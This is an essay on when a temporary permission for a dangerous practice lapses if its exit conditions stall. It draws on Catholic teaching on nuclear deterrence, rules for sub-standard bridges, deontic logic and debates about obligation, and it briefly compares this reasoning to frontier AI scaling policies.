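# Tolerating a dangerous practice for the time being when its exit conditions go unmet

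## What a temporary permission for a dangerous practice contains

Provisional toleration means letting a dangerous practice continue for now without approving of it as a lasting arrangement. The usual defence, called a bridge justification, is that the practice may continue because it leads to a safer state or gives people time to reach one. This defence is much harder to accept once the promised progress stalls than while it is under way. In June 1982 Pope John Paul II told the United Nations that nuclear deterrence could still be morally acceptable as "a step on the way toward a progressive disarmament". Three decades later the great powers had fewer warheads but still relied on deterrence. Could a Catholic who had accepted deterrence on the pope's terms in 1982 still accept it then?

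Nuclear deterrence is the policy of threatening nuclear retaliation to prevent an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on it during the Cold War. *The Challenge of Peace*, a 1983 pastoral letter from the American National Conference of Catholic Bishops, took up the pope's words and gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance", but denied that it could serve as a long-term basis for peace. According to America Magazine's *From Deterrence to Abolition; Vatican Revises Stance on Weapons*, a Vatican official explained in December 2014 that the Church had accepted deterrence only as a step towards complete disarmament, and that the nuclear powers had not met this condition, or at least not fully. Pope Francis condemned the possession of nuclear weapons outright in November 2017, which the Arms Control Association's *Pope Condemns Having Nuclear Weapons* describes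 as a notable shift.

The other main case is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, expects such systems to bring great benefits but warns of new risks that call for effective safeguards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, calls for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a stated level of ability. On this account, development may continue because the safeguards will keep up with it. The company had issued eight versions of the policy by May 2026, and it called the February 2026 version a comprehensive rewrite.

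### The parts of a bridge justification

A complete bridge justification has six parts: an account of the danger, a reason for not stopping now, an exit condition, a duty to work towards that condition, a person who judges whether it has been met, and a default that applies if it isn't. The exit condition is the event, date or level of progress that should end the practice or the permission for it.

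Road engineers have had to write down most of what a temporary permission contains, because some of their bridges are too weak for the traffic and replacing them takes time. The British rules are in Highways England's *Management of sub-standard highway structures* (2020), which the company's successor, National Highways (2026), reissued with small corrections.

An engineer under these rules first assesses how likely the bridge is to fail and what a failure would do. A bridge that poses an immediate and unacceptable risk to the public drops out of the scheme, and the authority must urgently cut the load on it, prop it or close it rather than wait for its replacement. Other bridges fall short only in a calculation, which does not by itself mean that they are about to collapse, and these can stay in use under restrictions. Without this assessment, the authority would not know which kind of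 bridge it had, and it would have no baseline for judging five years later whether the danger had grown.

A weak bridge is kept open mostly because people need to cross the river. Highways England has engineers consider the disruption to traffic alongside the reduction in risk. If the authority gives no such reason, a plan for a new bridge does not justify traffic on the old one. The reason can also lapse early. If another crossing opens a mile upstream, there may no longer be a case for keeping the weak bridge open, even though its replacement is on schedule.

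Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) sets out six prohibitions for states that want lasting peace, and it allows rulers to delay carrying out three of them, including the one that abolishes standing armies. It permits the delay "to prevent precipitation which might injure the goal striven for". Kant's ruler therefore waits to protect the goal itself, not to help the people affected, as the road authority does for drivers. This reason ties the delay more closely to the goal and stops applying as soon as waiting no longer helps.

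Kant also insisted that rulers must not lose sight of the end or postpone it indefinitely. But he named no date, so nobody could show that they were late, just as nobody could show that a road authority was late if it had promised a new bridge "in due course". The British exit condition is firmer because it keeps the restrictions in place until somebody has strengthened or replaced the bridge and the authority has formally confirmed that it is no longer sub-standard.

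An exit condition is only a forecast unless someone has a duty to bring it about. Without that duty, the authority could sincerely regret each year that it had no new bridge, yet do nothing to get one built. Highways England imposes such a duty by requiring that sub-standard structures get priority in the programme of strengthening and replacement. The American bishops did the same when they insisted that progress away from deterrence "must not be delayed".

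The two remaining parts of a temporary permission are the judge and the default, and a bridge collapse in India shows what can happen without them. In June 2025 an iron footbridge over the Indrayani River near Pune gave way under a crowd of tourists, killing at least four people. According to the Free Press Journal's *EXPLAINED*, the district administration had found the bridge dilapidated in 2023 and prohibited its use. The default on paper was therefore no crossing, but nobody kept people off. Visitors ignored a warning board, and local people said that motorcycles used the bridge regularly. After the collapse, a senior official of the district council said it was still not clear who had been responsible for the bridge's upkeep.

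The state government had approved 80 million rupees for the replacement bridge in July 2024 and begun tendering that October, but the public works department issued the work order only days before the collapse (Hindustan Times, 2025). This progress was real, if slow, but it did not protect the people standing on the old bridge. Justifying a temporary permission requires some control of the danger in the meantime as well as progress towards the exit.

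In Britain, engineers propose interim measures for a bridge, and an approving authority must agree to them in writing. If the bridge is to be monitored, the engineers must set trigger levels in advance, along with the action to take if a reading passes them. A late replacement triggers no comparable response. The planned period for interim measures may not exceed two years, after which the authority holds a formal review and may agree to continue them. The review clauses don't limit the number of renewals. According to the same rules, the possibility of damage grows the longer monitoring goes on, particularly on busy routes. An authority could therefore meet every deadline while the bridge became steadily less safe.

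In September 1979, Cardinal John Krol testified for the American bishops before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and described what would happen by default if negotiations failed to phase out nuclear deterrence. The bishops would tolerate possession of nuclear weapons as the lesser of two evils as long as negotiations moved towards that goal. If hope of that disappeared, Krol said, the Church's attitude "would almost certainly have to shift" to uncompromising condemnation. Crisis Magazine's *The Phenomenon of Rhetoric* points out that the second draft of the bishops' 1983 letter quoted this testimony without the word "almost". Without it, Krol's confident prediction about what the Church would conclude reads more like a rule that would apply automatically.

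### Toleration, approval and risk to other people

To tolerate something is to object to it but put up with it anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* divides the idea into an objection, a reason for acceptance that outweighs the objection in the circumstances without cancelling it, and a limit beyond which the reasons for rejection outweigh those for acceptance. Without the objection, the attitude is indifference or approval. An observer may not be able to tell the difference, because traffic crosses a weak bridge in the same way whether the authority is worried about it or has stopped thinking about it.

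Whether people tolerate a dangerous practice or approve of it shows in how they respond to proposals that would make it more permanent. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops declined to extend its acceptance of deterrence to every new weapon or doctrine, and it conceded that some of its members feared governments would use even conditional acceptance to support an arms build-up. Cardinal Roger Mahony later reported a complaint by the Holy See's representative at the United Nations that deterrence had become "institutionalized", a permanent rationale for spending on nuclear arsenals. If the complaint was right, the policy had moved from toleration to approval without any announcement.

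Goethe thought that tolerance should be a temporary attitude that leads to recognition. He meant tolerance of people, which should end in full acceptance. Tolerance of a dangerous practice should normally end with the danger removed, but acceptance can sometimes be reasonable. Under the British rules, for example, an authority may make a bridge's weight limit permanent if reviews show that it works. The old objection no longer applies, because a limit that keeps every load within the bridge's strength deals with the danger. Acceptance would not be justified merely because people had spent years getting used to an overloaded bridge.

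It also matters who tolerates the practice. The bishops were judging a practice that others ran, whereas an AI developer that continues work it calls dangerous is asking other people to tolerate that work and has an interest in their answer.

Those other people bear much of the risk. An authority that leaves a weak bridge open risks the lives of drivers who may not know about the danger, while a man who knows the bridge is weak and walks over it alone risks his own life. Many real cases fall between these two. The visitors at Pune had walked past a warning, so the risk was partly their own. But if the bridge fell under the weight of the crowd, as a state minister said, each person who stepped onto it added to the danger for everyone else.

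Drivers exposed to the risk at least get across the river, but nuclear weapons endanger people who have no say in the policy and may get nothing from it. The Irish Catholic reported that Pope Francis spoke of a fear that affects "not only the parties in conflict but the entire human race". Frontier AI raises the same problem wherever a failure could harm people who never chose to use a model.

Someone who risks only his own life may extend the risk for another year if he likes, but an authority that does so prolongs the exposure of people who agreed to the first period at most, and often to nothing. It therefore matters far more who judges the exit conditions, and what happens by default, when the risk falls on others.

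### How a condition goes unmet

A stall is a period when the progress that a bridge justification relies on stops, reverses or falls behind the growth of the danger. Some causes of stalls reflect worse on the people in charge than others.

Sometimes a dangerous practice continues while nobody works on a replacement. Harshadsinh Parmar, a district councillor in the Indian state of Gujarat, began writing to the roads department about the Gambhira bridge in 2021. In August 2022 he asked it to declare the bridge unsafe, close it to vehicles and build another, according to Asianet Newsable. Part of the bridge fell into the river in July 2025, and at least 20 people died. Days later, the state government approved a new bridge alongside it, according to The Tribune's *Gujarat govt sanctions new bridge parallel to collapsed structure in Vadodara* (2025). If no serious work on a replacement had begun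 before then, the old bridge was never in a period of transition.

An outsider may find it hard to tell whether people have tried and failed or have not tried. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops described the record of arms control in both ways within a few paragraphs. It credited governments with "serious efforts", from the Baruch plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy to the two rounds of strategic arms talks of the 1970s, but judged the results far too limited for the size of the risk. It then found that the superpowers had not kept their promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 to make serious efforts to control and reduce their arsenals. A government can plead bad luck in answer to the first judgment, but much less easily in answer to the second.

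Progress can also be reversed. The bishops noted that states exporting nuclear material seemed to have gradually relaxed the controls envisaged in the same treaty. Counting signed agreements would not reveal this loss, because the treaty was still in force.

In other cases the work goes forward but the danger grows faster. By 2014 American and Russian negotiators had substantially reduced their countries' nuclear stockpiles. America Magazine reported that Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, the Holy See's envoy in Geneva, nevertheless suggested that deterrence was no longer justifiable, because the risks of an accident or of terrorists obtaining nuclear material had become too great. Whether or not he was right about those risks, a falling number of warheads cannot alone settle whether deterrence is justifiable, because progress has to be measured against the danger.

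Finally, those in charge may rewrite the exit condition. This can be innocent, as when an engineer discovers that steel plates will make the old bridge as strong as the planned new one and the authority drops the replacement. It is different if the authority misses its date for the new bridge and then announces that regular inspection was the real aim all along. The two cases differ in whether the new condition protects the public as well as the old one did, and in whether the change came from a discovery or a missed deadline.

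Moralists disagree about whether the permission still holds when progress toward the exit conditions stops. Some say it ends, because the progress was what made the practice acceptable. Others say it lasts as long as stopping the practice would be worse than continuing it, whatever anyone promised at the start. Still others say there was never a permission, either because the practice commits people to intending something they must not do or because nobody may put people in such danger without their consent.

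These views divide further over three questions. The first is whether past failures count against continuing, or whether only future harms and benefits matter. The second is how to tell a stall from slow progress, and who should judge. The third is whether a temporary measure delays its own replacement by making the danger easier to live with.

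## What follows logically when the condition of a permission fails

Suppose a road authority may keep a weak bridge open if work on its replacement is on schedule, and the work then falls behind. It doesn't follow from the permission alone that the bridge must now close, though many people would say it must, and they may be right.

### Permission given a condition

Logicians write P(a|c) for "a is permitted given c". Here a stands for keeping the bridge open and c for the work being on schedule. Suppose Norfolk and Suffolk both have the rule P(a|c). Norfolk also requires a weak bridge to close when the work falls behind, while Suffolk lets it stay open with a lower speed limit. If the work falls behind in both counties, Norfolk must close its bridge but Suffolk need not. P(a|c) and not-c are true in both counties, so together they don't determine whether a bridge may stay open.

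Georg Henrik von Wright, a founder of modern deontic logic (the logic of duties and permissions), proved that if something is permitted unconditionally, it is also permitted under any particular circumstances. The proof is in *Deontic Logic*, a chapter of his *Norm and Action* (1963), and it leads to the same conclusion. Someone who thinks the bridge may stay open whatever happens must also accept P(a|c). If P(a|c) and not-c together implied a prohibition, this person would contradict himself as soon as the work fell behind, but his view plainly remains consistent.

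A prohibition does follow if the permission meant "only if c". The authority then has a duty in addition to the permission P(a|c), because it must not keep the bridge open given not-c. People often leave the "only" unsaid. In one of von Wright's examples, a child may see his friends in the evening if he has finished his homework before dinner. If he goes out with his homework undone, he can't very well plead that nobody mentioned this case, because his parents would hardly have mentioned the homework if it made no difference. Likewise, someone who defends a dangerous practice by pointing to progress usually means that the practice would be unacceptable without it. Cardinal Krol nearly said so in 1979, whereas readers of the pope's 1982 phrase, "a step on the way", have to supply the "only" themselves.

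The prohibition may also come from a general duty not to expose people to serious danger. A bridge permission would then be an exception to that duty, and the duty would apply again when the exception lapses. A critic who argues this way has to defend the general duty separately, because it doesn't follow from P(a|c).

### Silence and express permission

Lawgivers have never considered most of the things people might do, and new kinds of act keep appearing. In *The Analysis of Norms*, another chapter of the same book, von Wright therefore distinguished two senses of permission. An act is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it, and strongly permitted if, roughly, the authority has considered it and decided to allow it. In an example from *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020), a set of rules expressly allows people to keep cats or not to keep them, but does not mention bobcats. Keeping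 a cat is strongly permitted, while keeping a bobcat is only weakly permitted.

For a long time most deontic logicians treated permission as the absence of a contrary duty, according to *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012). That treatment erases the difference between strong and weak permission, which matters a good deal after a stall. While the work is on schedule, the bridge has a strong permission. When the work falls behind, that permission no longer covers it, and the bridge has at best a weak one, like the bobcat. Its managers can still say that nobody has forbidden them to keep it open, but not that someone looked at the danger in these circumstances and accepted it.

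The rule for unregulated acts determines who now has to prove their case. If whatever isn't forbidden is permitted, the bridge stays open until its critics find a prohibition. If dangerous practices are forbidden unless someone has expressly permitted them, it closes until its managers obtain a new permission. Von Wright regarded the first rule, which favours the managers, as a norm that a legal system may or may not contain. The managers therefore need to show that it applies to them, and can't claim it as a truth of logic.

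Von Wright pointed out that the opposite rule, "whatever isn't permitted is forbidden", can't hold for everything, because if the rules permitted neither doing a thing nor leaving it undone, both would be forbidden. He suggested restricting the rule to acts, or to omissions. But a rule restricted to acts would require the bridge to close if keeping it open counts as the act, and to stay open if closing it does. Anyone who writes a default for a stalled practice should therefore name what has to stop.

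Permissions also differ in how firmly they bind whoever gives them. Von Wright noted that a declaration of toleration may express only an intention not to interfere, or it may be a promise. A government that tells a company it has no plans to intervene can change its mind if progress stalls, without breaking its word. But if it has promised the company ten undisturbed years regardless of progress, intervening after five would break that promise, which is a good reason not to make such a promise about something dangerous.

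### Effort, results and expectation

Whether a condition has failed depends on what kind of condition it was. Suppose a dangerous bridge may stay open only while the authority is seriously trying to replace it. Unspent money, vacant engineering posts or a year without a call for tenders would show that this condition had failed. A flood that swept away the new foundations would not, because the authority could still have been trying seriously.

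For example, an old bridge may be allowed to stay open until the end of 2027, on the condition that its replacement is carrying traffic by then. If a flood delays the replacement beyond that date, the condition has still failed. The flood may excuse the authority from blame, but it doesn't make the old bridge any stronger.

Alternatively, the bridge may stay open for as long as engineers can reasonably expect a replacement within five years. This condition fails as soon as a survey finds that the riverbed can't support the new piers, even if every deadline so far has been met and everyone is working hard. It can still hold after a missed deadline if the engineers have good reason to think they can catch up.

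People who defend a practice sometimes promise results at the start, then point to their efforts when the results don't come. This makes their position much easier to defend, because an authority can keep trying for thirty years. A condition on results is harder to evade, but it treats bad luck and neglect alike. For a danger to the public, such as an unsafe bridge, I think a condition on expected results usually fits best, because people who use the bridge care about how much longer they will be exposed. This condition requires a forecast from someone who doesn't also manage the bridge.

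The kind of condition also helps to show whether a permission has ended or was never valid. Suppose that in 2020 engineers had good grounds to expect a new bridge by 2025, but a survey in 2023 showed that it would not be ready by then. The permission to keep the old bridge open was valid for three years and then ended, so the authority did nothing wrong by keeping it open in 2021. Now suppose that officials already had the same findings in 2020. Nobody who had read them could reasonably have expected the new bridge by 2025, so the permission was never valid, although drivers would have noticed no difference.

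In both cases the authority must now deal with the danger. In the hidden survey case, it also owes something to the people it exposed from 2020 onwards, perhaps an apology or compensation. A permission can also be invalid because nobody had the right to grant it, and then no amount of progress would have made it valid.

### Duties after a failure

A fallback duty is what an agent ought to do once it has failed in a first duty. People who have hurt a friend ought to apologise, for example, although they ought not to have hurt the friend at all. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation. In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that such duties are surprisingly hard to express in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* sets out his puzzle in four sentences:

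1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones doesn't go.

All four sentences could easily be true together, but they are inconsistent in standard deontic logic. Here O means "it ought to be that", g means that Jones goes, and t means that he tells his neighbours. The first two sentences become O(g) and O(if g, then t), which imply O(t). The last two become "if not-g, then O(not-t)" and "not-g", which imply O(not-t). Jones therefore ought to tell his neighbours and ought not to tell them, which an axiom of standard deontic logic rules out.

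A road authority can face the same problem. It ought to open the new bridge this year, and if it does, it ought not to waste money propping up the old one. If it doesn't, it ought to prop up the old one. Suppose the new bridge doesn't open. An official could then cite the original plan as a reason not to pay for the props, but he would be working out this year's duties as if the new bridge had opened.

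One way to avoid the contradiction is to say when each duty applies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* uses the example of someone who promises on Monday to help a friend on Friday. On Monday she can still keep the promise, so it isn't yet true that she ought to apologise on Saturday. Once it is settled on Friday that she won't help, the duty to apologise begins to apply. On this account, a fallback duty applies only when the failure has already happened or can no longer be avoided. This is a problem for stalled projects, because a late bridge could always be built next year. A deadline solves part of the problem, because once it has passed, the failure to meet it is settled even if the bridge could still be built.

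Dates don't help with another of the encyclopedia's examples. The rules for some cottages forbid dogs. They also forbid a warning sign if there is no dog, but require one if there is. An owner who has a dog ought today both to put up a sign and to have no dog. Dangerous practices seem to me more like the dog than like the broken promise. A promise for Friday can't be kept once Friday has passed, but the owner can still remove the dog and an authority can still close its bridge.

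The logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones distinguish ideal duties from actual ones. Ideally, the woman keeps her promise and doesn't apologise, but her actual duty is to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which of these duties should guide her. She can't fulfil both. The answer matters for a stalled practice because an agent that treats its first duty as merely ideal has in effect dropped it without saying so.

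Whether an agent that has failed to make progress must stop, scale down, or continue and repair the failure depends on how good or bad each option now is. None of these solutions determines which it must do, but Michael McKinsey's theory of levels of obligation at least shows how the options relate to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains the theory with an example. Ben can press one of three buttons, which kill one, two and three people respectively, or press none, in which case nobody dies. He presses the one that kills three. On McKinsey's view he has failed in three duties: to press nothing, failing that to kill only one person, and failing that to kill only two.

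Suppose that closing the bridge is now best, restricting it to cars is next best, and leaving it open to lorries is worst. An authority that refuses to close it still ought to keep lorries off. If it does neither, it fails twice, so it can't use its broken promise as an excuse for dropping the lesser safeguard. The order could be different elsewhere. If closure would cut a town off from its hospital, restricting the bridge to cars might be best. If the new bridge were two weeks from opening and engineers could watch the old one closely until then, it could be best to continue as before while hurrying the work.

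### Stopping as a way to comply

The demand that a dangerous practice be accompanied by progress has two readings. The narrow-scope reading is "if you continue, you ought to make progress", where "ought" covers only the progress. The wide-scope reading is "you ought to either stop or make progress", where "ought" covers the whole choice.

Suppose an authority keeps a weak bridge open for ten years without working on a replacement, then closes it. From the day of the closure, the authority satisfies the wide-scope duty, which is either to make progress on a replacement or to close the bridge. On the narrow-scope reading, it owed people progress during those ten years, and closing the bridge does not provide that progress. At most, the closure ends that duty from then on. Residents who have lost their only crossing are likely to prefer the narrow-scope reading.

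The wide-scope duty also doesn't become a duty to stop merely because no progress is being made. As long as progress is possible, the authority can comply by either making progress or stopping, and it breaches the duty every day it does neither. If progress becomes impossible, it can comply only by stopping.

In *Contrary-to-Duty Scenarios, Deontic Dilemmas, and Transmission Principles* (2018), Benjamin Kiesewetter uses an example to argue that "ought" takes wide scope over a conditional. You ought to see your doctor and must take a day off work to do so, but if you took the day off, you would stay at home and worry. On a narrow reading, if you won't see the doctor, you ought not to take the day off. Since you won't see the doctor, you ought to go to work, and so your own reluctance has given you a duty that conflicts with seeing the doctor. Kiesewetter thinks you ought instead to make sure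 that, if you won't see the doctor, you don't take the day off. You can comply with that by going to the doctor.

Stephen White objects that this wide-scope duty follows trivially from the duty to see the doctor, so it can't reflect the fact that an idle day off makes things worse. Kiesewetter answers that the inference relies on a dubious principle, by which "you ought to send the letter" would imply "you ought to send the letter or burn it". And even if the duty were trivial, the harm of an idle day off would explain why it is more important to avoid taking the day off without seeing the doctor.

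White's worry has a counterpart in arguments about dangerous practices. In standard deontic logic, "the authority ought to stop" entails "the authority ought to stop or make progress", just as it entails "the authority ought to stop or paint the bridge green". Someone who thinks that nuclear deterrence must end at once can therefore accept "stop or make progress" without conceding that progress would make deterrence acceptable. Supporters of a conditional permission also believe that continuing while making progress is permissible. Two people could sign the same declaration and discover their disagreement only after a breakthrough in negotiations.

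### Beginning what one will not finish

So far the stall has come as a surprise, but sometimes an agent can foresee it. In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed the case of Professor Procrastinate, which they adapted from a 1978 example by Holly Goldman, who now publishes as Holly Smith. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a graduate student asks Procrastinate to review the paper he will present when applying for jobs. If she agrees and reviews it, he will get a first-rate job. If she declines, he will find a less helpful reader and get a second-rate job. If she agrees and doesn't review it, he will get no job. She is able to review it, but if she agreed, she wouldn't. Should she agree?

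Possibilists say she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action she can take, while actualists say she should not, because what would actually happen if she agreed is worse than if she declined.

Suppose that beginning a practice and reaching its exit is worth 10, never beginning is worth 5, and beginning and then stalling is worth 0. A possibilist compares 10 with 5 and begins, while an actualist who knows that he will stall compares 0 with 5 and does not. If the actualist is unsure and has a probability p of reaching the exit, beginning has an expected value of 10p, which is more than 5 only if p is above one half. With a 30 per cent chance, beginning is worth 3, so he should not begin.

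The threshold rises if a stall is dangerous. If the old bridge might collapse while the work is stuck, beginning and stalling might be worth −20 instead of 0. Beginning is then worth 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20, and p has to be above five sixths.

Possibilists can take account of probabilities. Michael Zimmerman's version of the view ranks courses of action by their expected value but considers every course that the agent can intentionally take. On this version, an authority could take account of the chance of a flood but not of the chance that it will lose interest. Possibilism is less useful to governments than it looks, because ministers who begin a twenty-year programme will not be there to finish it and have little control over their successors. They have to consider what their successors are likely to do, unless we treat the state as one agent that persists through every election.

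The most common objection to possibilism is that it requires Procrastinate to agree to write the review, which would bring about the worst outcome because she won't write it. Patricia Greenspan and Zimmerman reply that she has an unconditional duty to agree and write the review, and a conditional duty to decline given that she won't write it. The conditional duty is much like the fallback duties in Chisholm's puzzle.

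Another objection is that a friend who knew her habits ought to advise her to decline. Fred Feldman answers that the best advice isn't always true. If hundreds of lives depend on a child turning right, and he always does the opposite of what he is told, we should not tell him to turn right, even though he ought to. I find this convincing, so I think possibilism offers little protection from an outside judge. A regulator deciding whether to let an AI developer begin something risky on a promise of later safeguards is in the friend's position, and may refuse because the developer is unreliable, even if the developer could keep the promise.

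Actualism has the opposite fault of letting unreliable people off too easily. On this view, Procrastinate has no duty to help her student because she is the kind of person who wouldn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualism implies that he ought to kill the one, even though he could kill nobody.

Jackson and Pargetter soften this by making duties relative to a set of options. Procrastinate ought to decline if her only options are agreeing and declining, but she ought to agree and write the review if that is also an option. She can't do both, but in a passage that appears in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) they argue that she can still do everything she ought. If she agreed and wrote the review, agreeing would not lead to failure, so she would have no duty to decline. This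 requires them to deny that a duty to agree and write includes a duty to agree. An "ought" of this kind is also of little use in deciding what to do because, as Kiesewetter adds, someone who believed in both duties and knew she couldn't fulfil them together would have to intend incompatible things or fail to intend something she thought she ought to do.

Other positions fall in between. Securitists such as Douglas Portmore ask what the agent can make sure of now. If a firm decision today would lead Procrastinate to write the review, she ought to agree and write it, but if no decision today would do so, she ought to decline. Travis Timmerman and Yishai Cohen separate a moral "ought", which requires the best a person can do, from a practical "ought", which accounts for her failings and may recommend a lesser wrong now to prevent a worse one later.

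Securitism seems to me the most helpful of these views for someone planning a temporary measure, because it draws attention to what can be settled in advance. An authority that signs the construction contract and puts the money out of its own reach before it opens the old bridge changes what it can ensure. Possibilists have trouble explaining why it should take such precautions. As Timmerman and Philip Swenson point out, possibilism may not require people to correct their own bad tendencies. On that view, if an authority could finish the bridge just as well without the precautions, it has no duty to take them, even if everyone knows that it won't finish otherwise.

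All this concerns whether to begin. After a stall the numbers are different, because never beginning is no longer an option. Suppose finishing late is worth 8, resuming and stalling again is worth 0, and stopping now is worth only 2 because the town has come to depend on the crossing. If the probability of finishing this time is q, resuming is worth 8q, which is better than stopping when q is above one quarter.

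On the actualist's calculation, an authority that began with a 30 per cent chance of finishing should not have begun. But if its chance is still 30 per cent, resuming is worth 2.4 and it should carry on. Another authority was right to begin with an 80 per cent chance, but if the stall has shown that its chance is now only 10 per cent, resuming is worth 0.8 and it should stop. A possibilist would tell both to resume, even after a tenth stall, provided that finishing is within their control. These calculations leave out sunk costs and the harm that the practice has already done.

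## The view that permission ends when progress stops

On this view, people may continue a dangerous practice only while it is leading to something safer. Once it no longer is, they must stop, even if stopping is difficult. Catholic popes and bishops developed this view most fully. They applied it to nuclear deterrence in the early 1980s, and for the next three decades they had to keep deciding whether the condition still held.

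### What the pope and the bishops accepted

In a message to the United Nations in June 1982, John Paul II judged deterrence acceptable "in current conditions", as a step towards disarmament and "certainly not as an end in itself". He added that nobody should be satisfied with this minimum, because it always carried a real danger of explosion. That August he told a meeting of scientists that deterrence could be neither a final goal nor a secure way of keeping the peace.

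Winters (1984), in *After Tension, Detente*, pointed out that the pope's passage on deterrence did not settle whether a government may intend to use its weapons, and that strictly speaking it might not even refer to nuclear deterrence. Winters doubted that this vagueness was an accident. The pope also did not say how fast disarmament should proceed or what would follow if it stopped.

In 1983 the American National Conference of Catholic Bishops filled some of these gaps. They called deterrence a stopgap that could be justified only if governments were firmly determined to seek arms control and disarmament. By adding the word "only", which the pope's phrase had not included, the bishops also prohibited relying on deterrence without that determination.

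They also set three criteria for judging policy. Deterrence could exist only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, which ruled out plans to fight a long nuclear war or to "prevail" in one. A government could keep enough weapons to deter an attack but could not seek superiority. Deterrence also had to be a step towards progressive disarmament, so every proposed weapon or change of doctrine had to be assessed for whether it made disarmament more or less likely.

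Applying these criteria, the bishops opposed missiles that were easy to destroy on the ground yet able to knock out the other side's missiles quickly, since such weapons seemed useful mainly for striking first. They asked for a verifiable halt by both superpowers to the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons, for deep cuts, and for a comprehensive test ban. A later reviewer could check whether governments had done these things.

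But the bishops gave some parts of the letter more authority than others. They presented the rule against deliberately killing civilians as binding on everyone. Their acceptance of deterrence was a prudential judgment, one that applies principles to facts that might change and that reasonable people might read differently. They expected Catholics to take such judgments seriously but did not treat them as binding in conscience.

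Bishops elsewhere reached similar conclusions in different ways. The Dutch bishops condemned every use of nuclear weapons but allowed governments to keep existing arsenals until negotiators could agree on reductions. The bishops of England and Wales postponed judgment and sent the government a list of questions. Winters found that none of the European bishops' conferences called for immediate, unilateral dismantling, and that all insisted the right to keep the arsenal was temporary.

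### Why a stall should end the permission

A time limit matters because danger accumulates. Suppose that deterrence carries a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year. The chance is a little under 10 per cent over ten years and about 63 per cent over a hundred. Someone could reasonably accept ten more years of risk to reach disarmament safely, but refuse a hundred. When negotiations collapse and nobody can say when they will resume, governments are in effect asking people to tolerate something closer to the hundred-year risk. The danger in the coming year may be no greater than before, but the earlier permission covered a shorter period.

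Progress also bears on whether the practice is necessary. The usual excuse for threatening mass destruction is that nothing else will prevent a nuclear attack. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued that nobody can claim this unless they have tried the alternatives and are still trying them, above all a sustained effort at disarmament by both sides. If she is right, a government that stops negotiating loses both its good intentions and its evidence that it has no choice. Similarly, a road authority that has never asked for tenders lacks evidence that a weak bridge is the only way across the river.

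In their editorial to *Nuclear Deterrence*, a collection of essays and Church documents, Nebel and Reichberg (2015) argue that the nuclear powers never used deterrence as a temporary means of allowing time for disarmament. They treated it as an essential part of their security policy and showed little willingness to give it up. Permission for a temporary measure doesn't cover a permanent one, even if the missiles, crews and targets are identical. On this argument, the bishops' permission may not have covered any government's policy even in 1983.

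These arguments show that the original justification for keeping the weapons no longer applies, so anyone who wants to keep them needs a new one. Abandoning them tomorrow might still be unsafe.

### Okin's criticism of the bishops

Okin (1984), in *Taking the Bishops Seriously*, argues that the bishops should have refused permission from the start, because their acceptance did not follow from their own premises and evidence. The letter itself shows the difficulty. American officials told the bishops that the United States did not target Soviet civilians as such, but its plans identified 60 military targets within the city of Moscow. The officials readily admitted that they were prepared to retaliate massively if necessary, and agreed that even attacks limited to military targets could kill almost as many people as attacks on the cities themselves.

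The bishops judged killing on this scale disproportionate, whether or not anyone intended it. They doubted that a nuclear war could stay limited, and they left the burden of proof on those who thought it could. It is therefore hard to name a retaliatory strike they would have allowed. It is equally hard to name a threat they could accept, unless a government may threaten what it may not do, which is a separate dispute.

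Okin also argues that the bishops' conditions are incompatible with the kind of deterrence they tried to justify. A government that is forbidden to aim at civilians will aim at military forces instead, and for that it wants accurate missiles. Such missiles threaten the other side's ability to retaliate, which gives it a reason to fire early in a crisis and to build more weapons. The bishops acknowledged this danger in their letter and opposed some of the missiles that created it, and Okin judged one accurate missile, the American Trident II, to be highly destabilising. A government that tried to spare civilians could therefore end up further from disarmament.

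She also says that even if the bishops' argument worked, it would not justify actual American policy at the time, and that nobody was seriously trying to meet their conditions. She concludes that people who take the bishops' principles seriously must become nuclear conscientious objectors and refuse to take part.

According to Bullert's *Catholic Bishops and Strategic Defense*, the bishops reviewed their letter in 1988 but did not respond to its many scholarly critics. The best reply to Okin therefore has to come from their other writings. In 1983 they explained that some people had urged them to condemn all deterrence because of the risk of uncontrollable escalation, and that doing so would require "highly technical judgments about hypothetical events". They did not advocate unilateral disarmament. In 1988 they appealed to a 1976 Vatican statement that a move beyond deterrence should not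 put the world in more danger than it already faces.

Together, these passages suggest that the bishops were comparing deterrence with the ways of ending it that were available at the time. Okin's premises about the wrongness of using nuclear weapons do not settle that comparison, because someone can believe that every nuclear strike would be a crime and still think that a strike would become more likely if one side suddenly gave up deterrence.

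This is a good reply, but it weakens the view that permission ends when progress stops. If deterrence is acceptable because abandoning it would be more dangerous, it remains acceptable when negotiations break down, since abandoning it is no safer than before. The bishops accepted deterrence because it was leading to disarmament and because there was no safer way out. When progress stops, the first reason no longer holds but the second still may, and the bishops never said which would then decide whether deterrence was acceptable.

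Okin's charge that nobody was seriously trying to disarm needs a different answer. By 1993 the United States had negotiated two treaties on strategic arms reductions, START I and START II, and the bishops could point to significant cuts, including in the most destabilising weapons. If they had withdrawn their acceptance in 1984, they would have given up on disarmament a few years before it began to succeed. Okin could respond that she was talking about effort in 1984, and that treaties that followed the end of the Cold War don't prove anyone was trying earlier. That would be a fair reply, but the case shows how risky it is to conclude from one bad year that progress has stopped.

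### The bishops' reviews of 1988 and 1993

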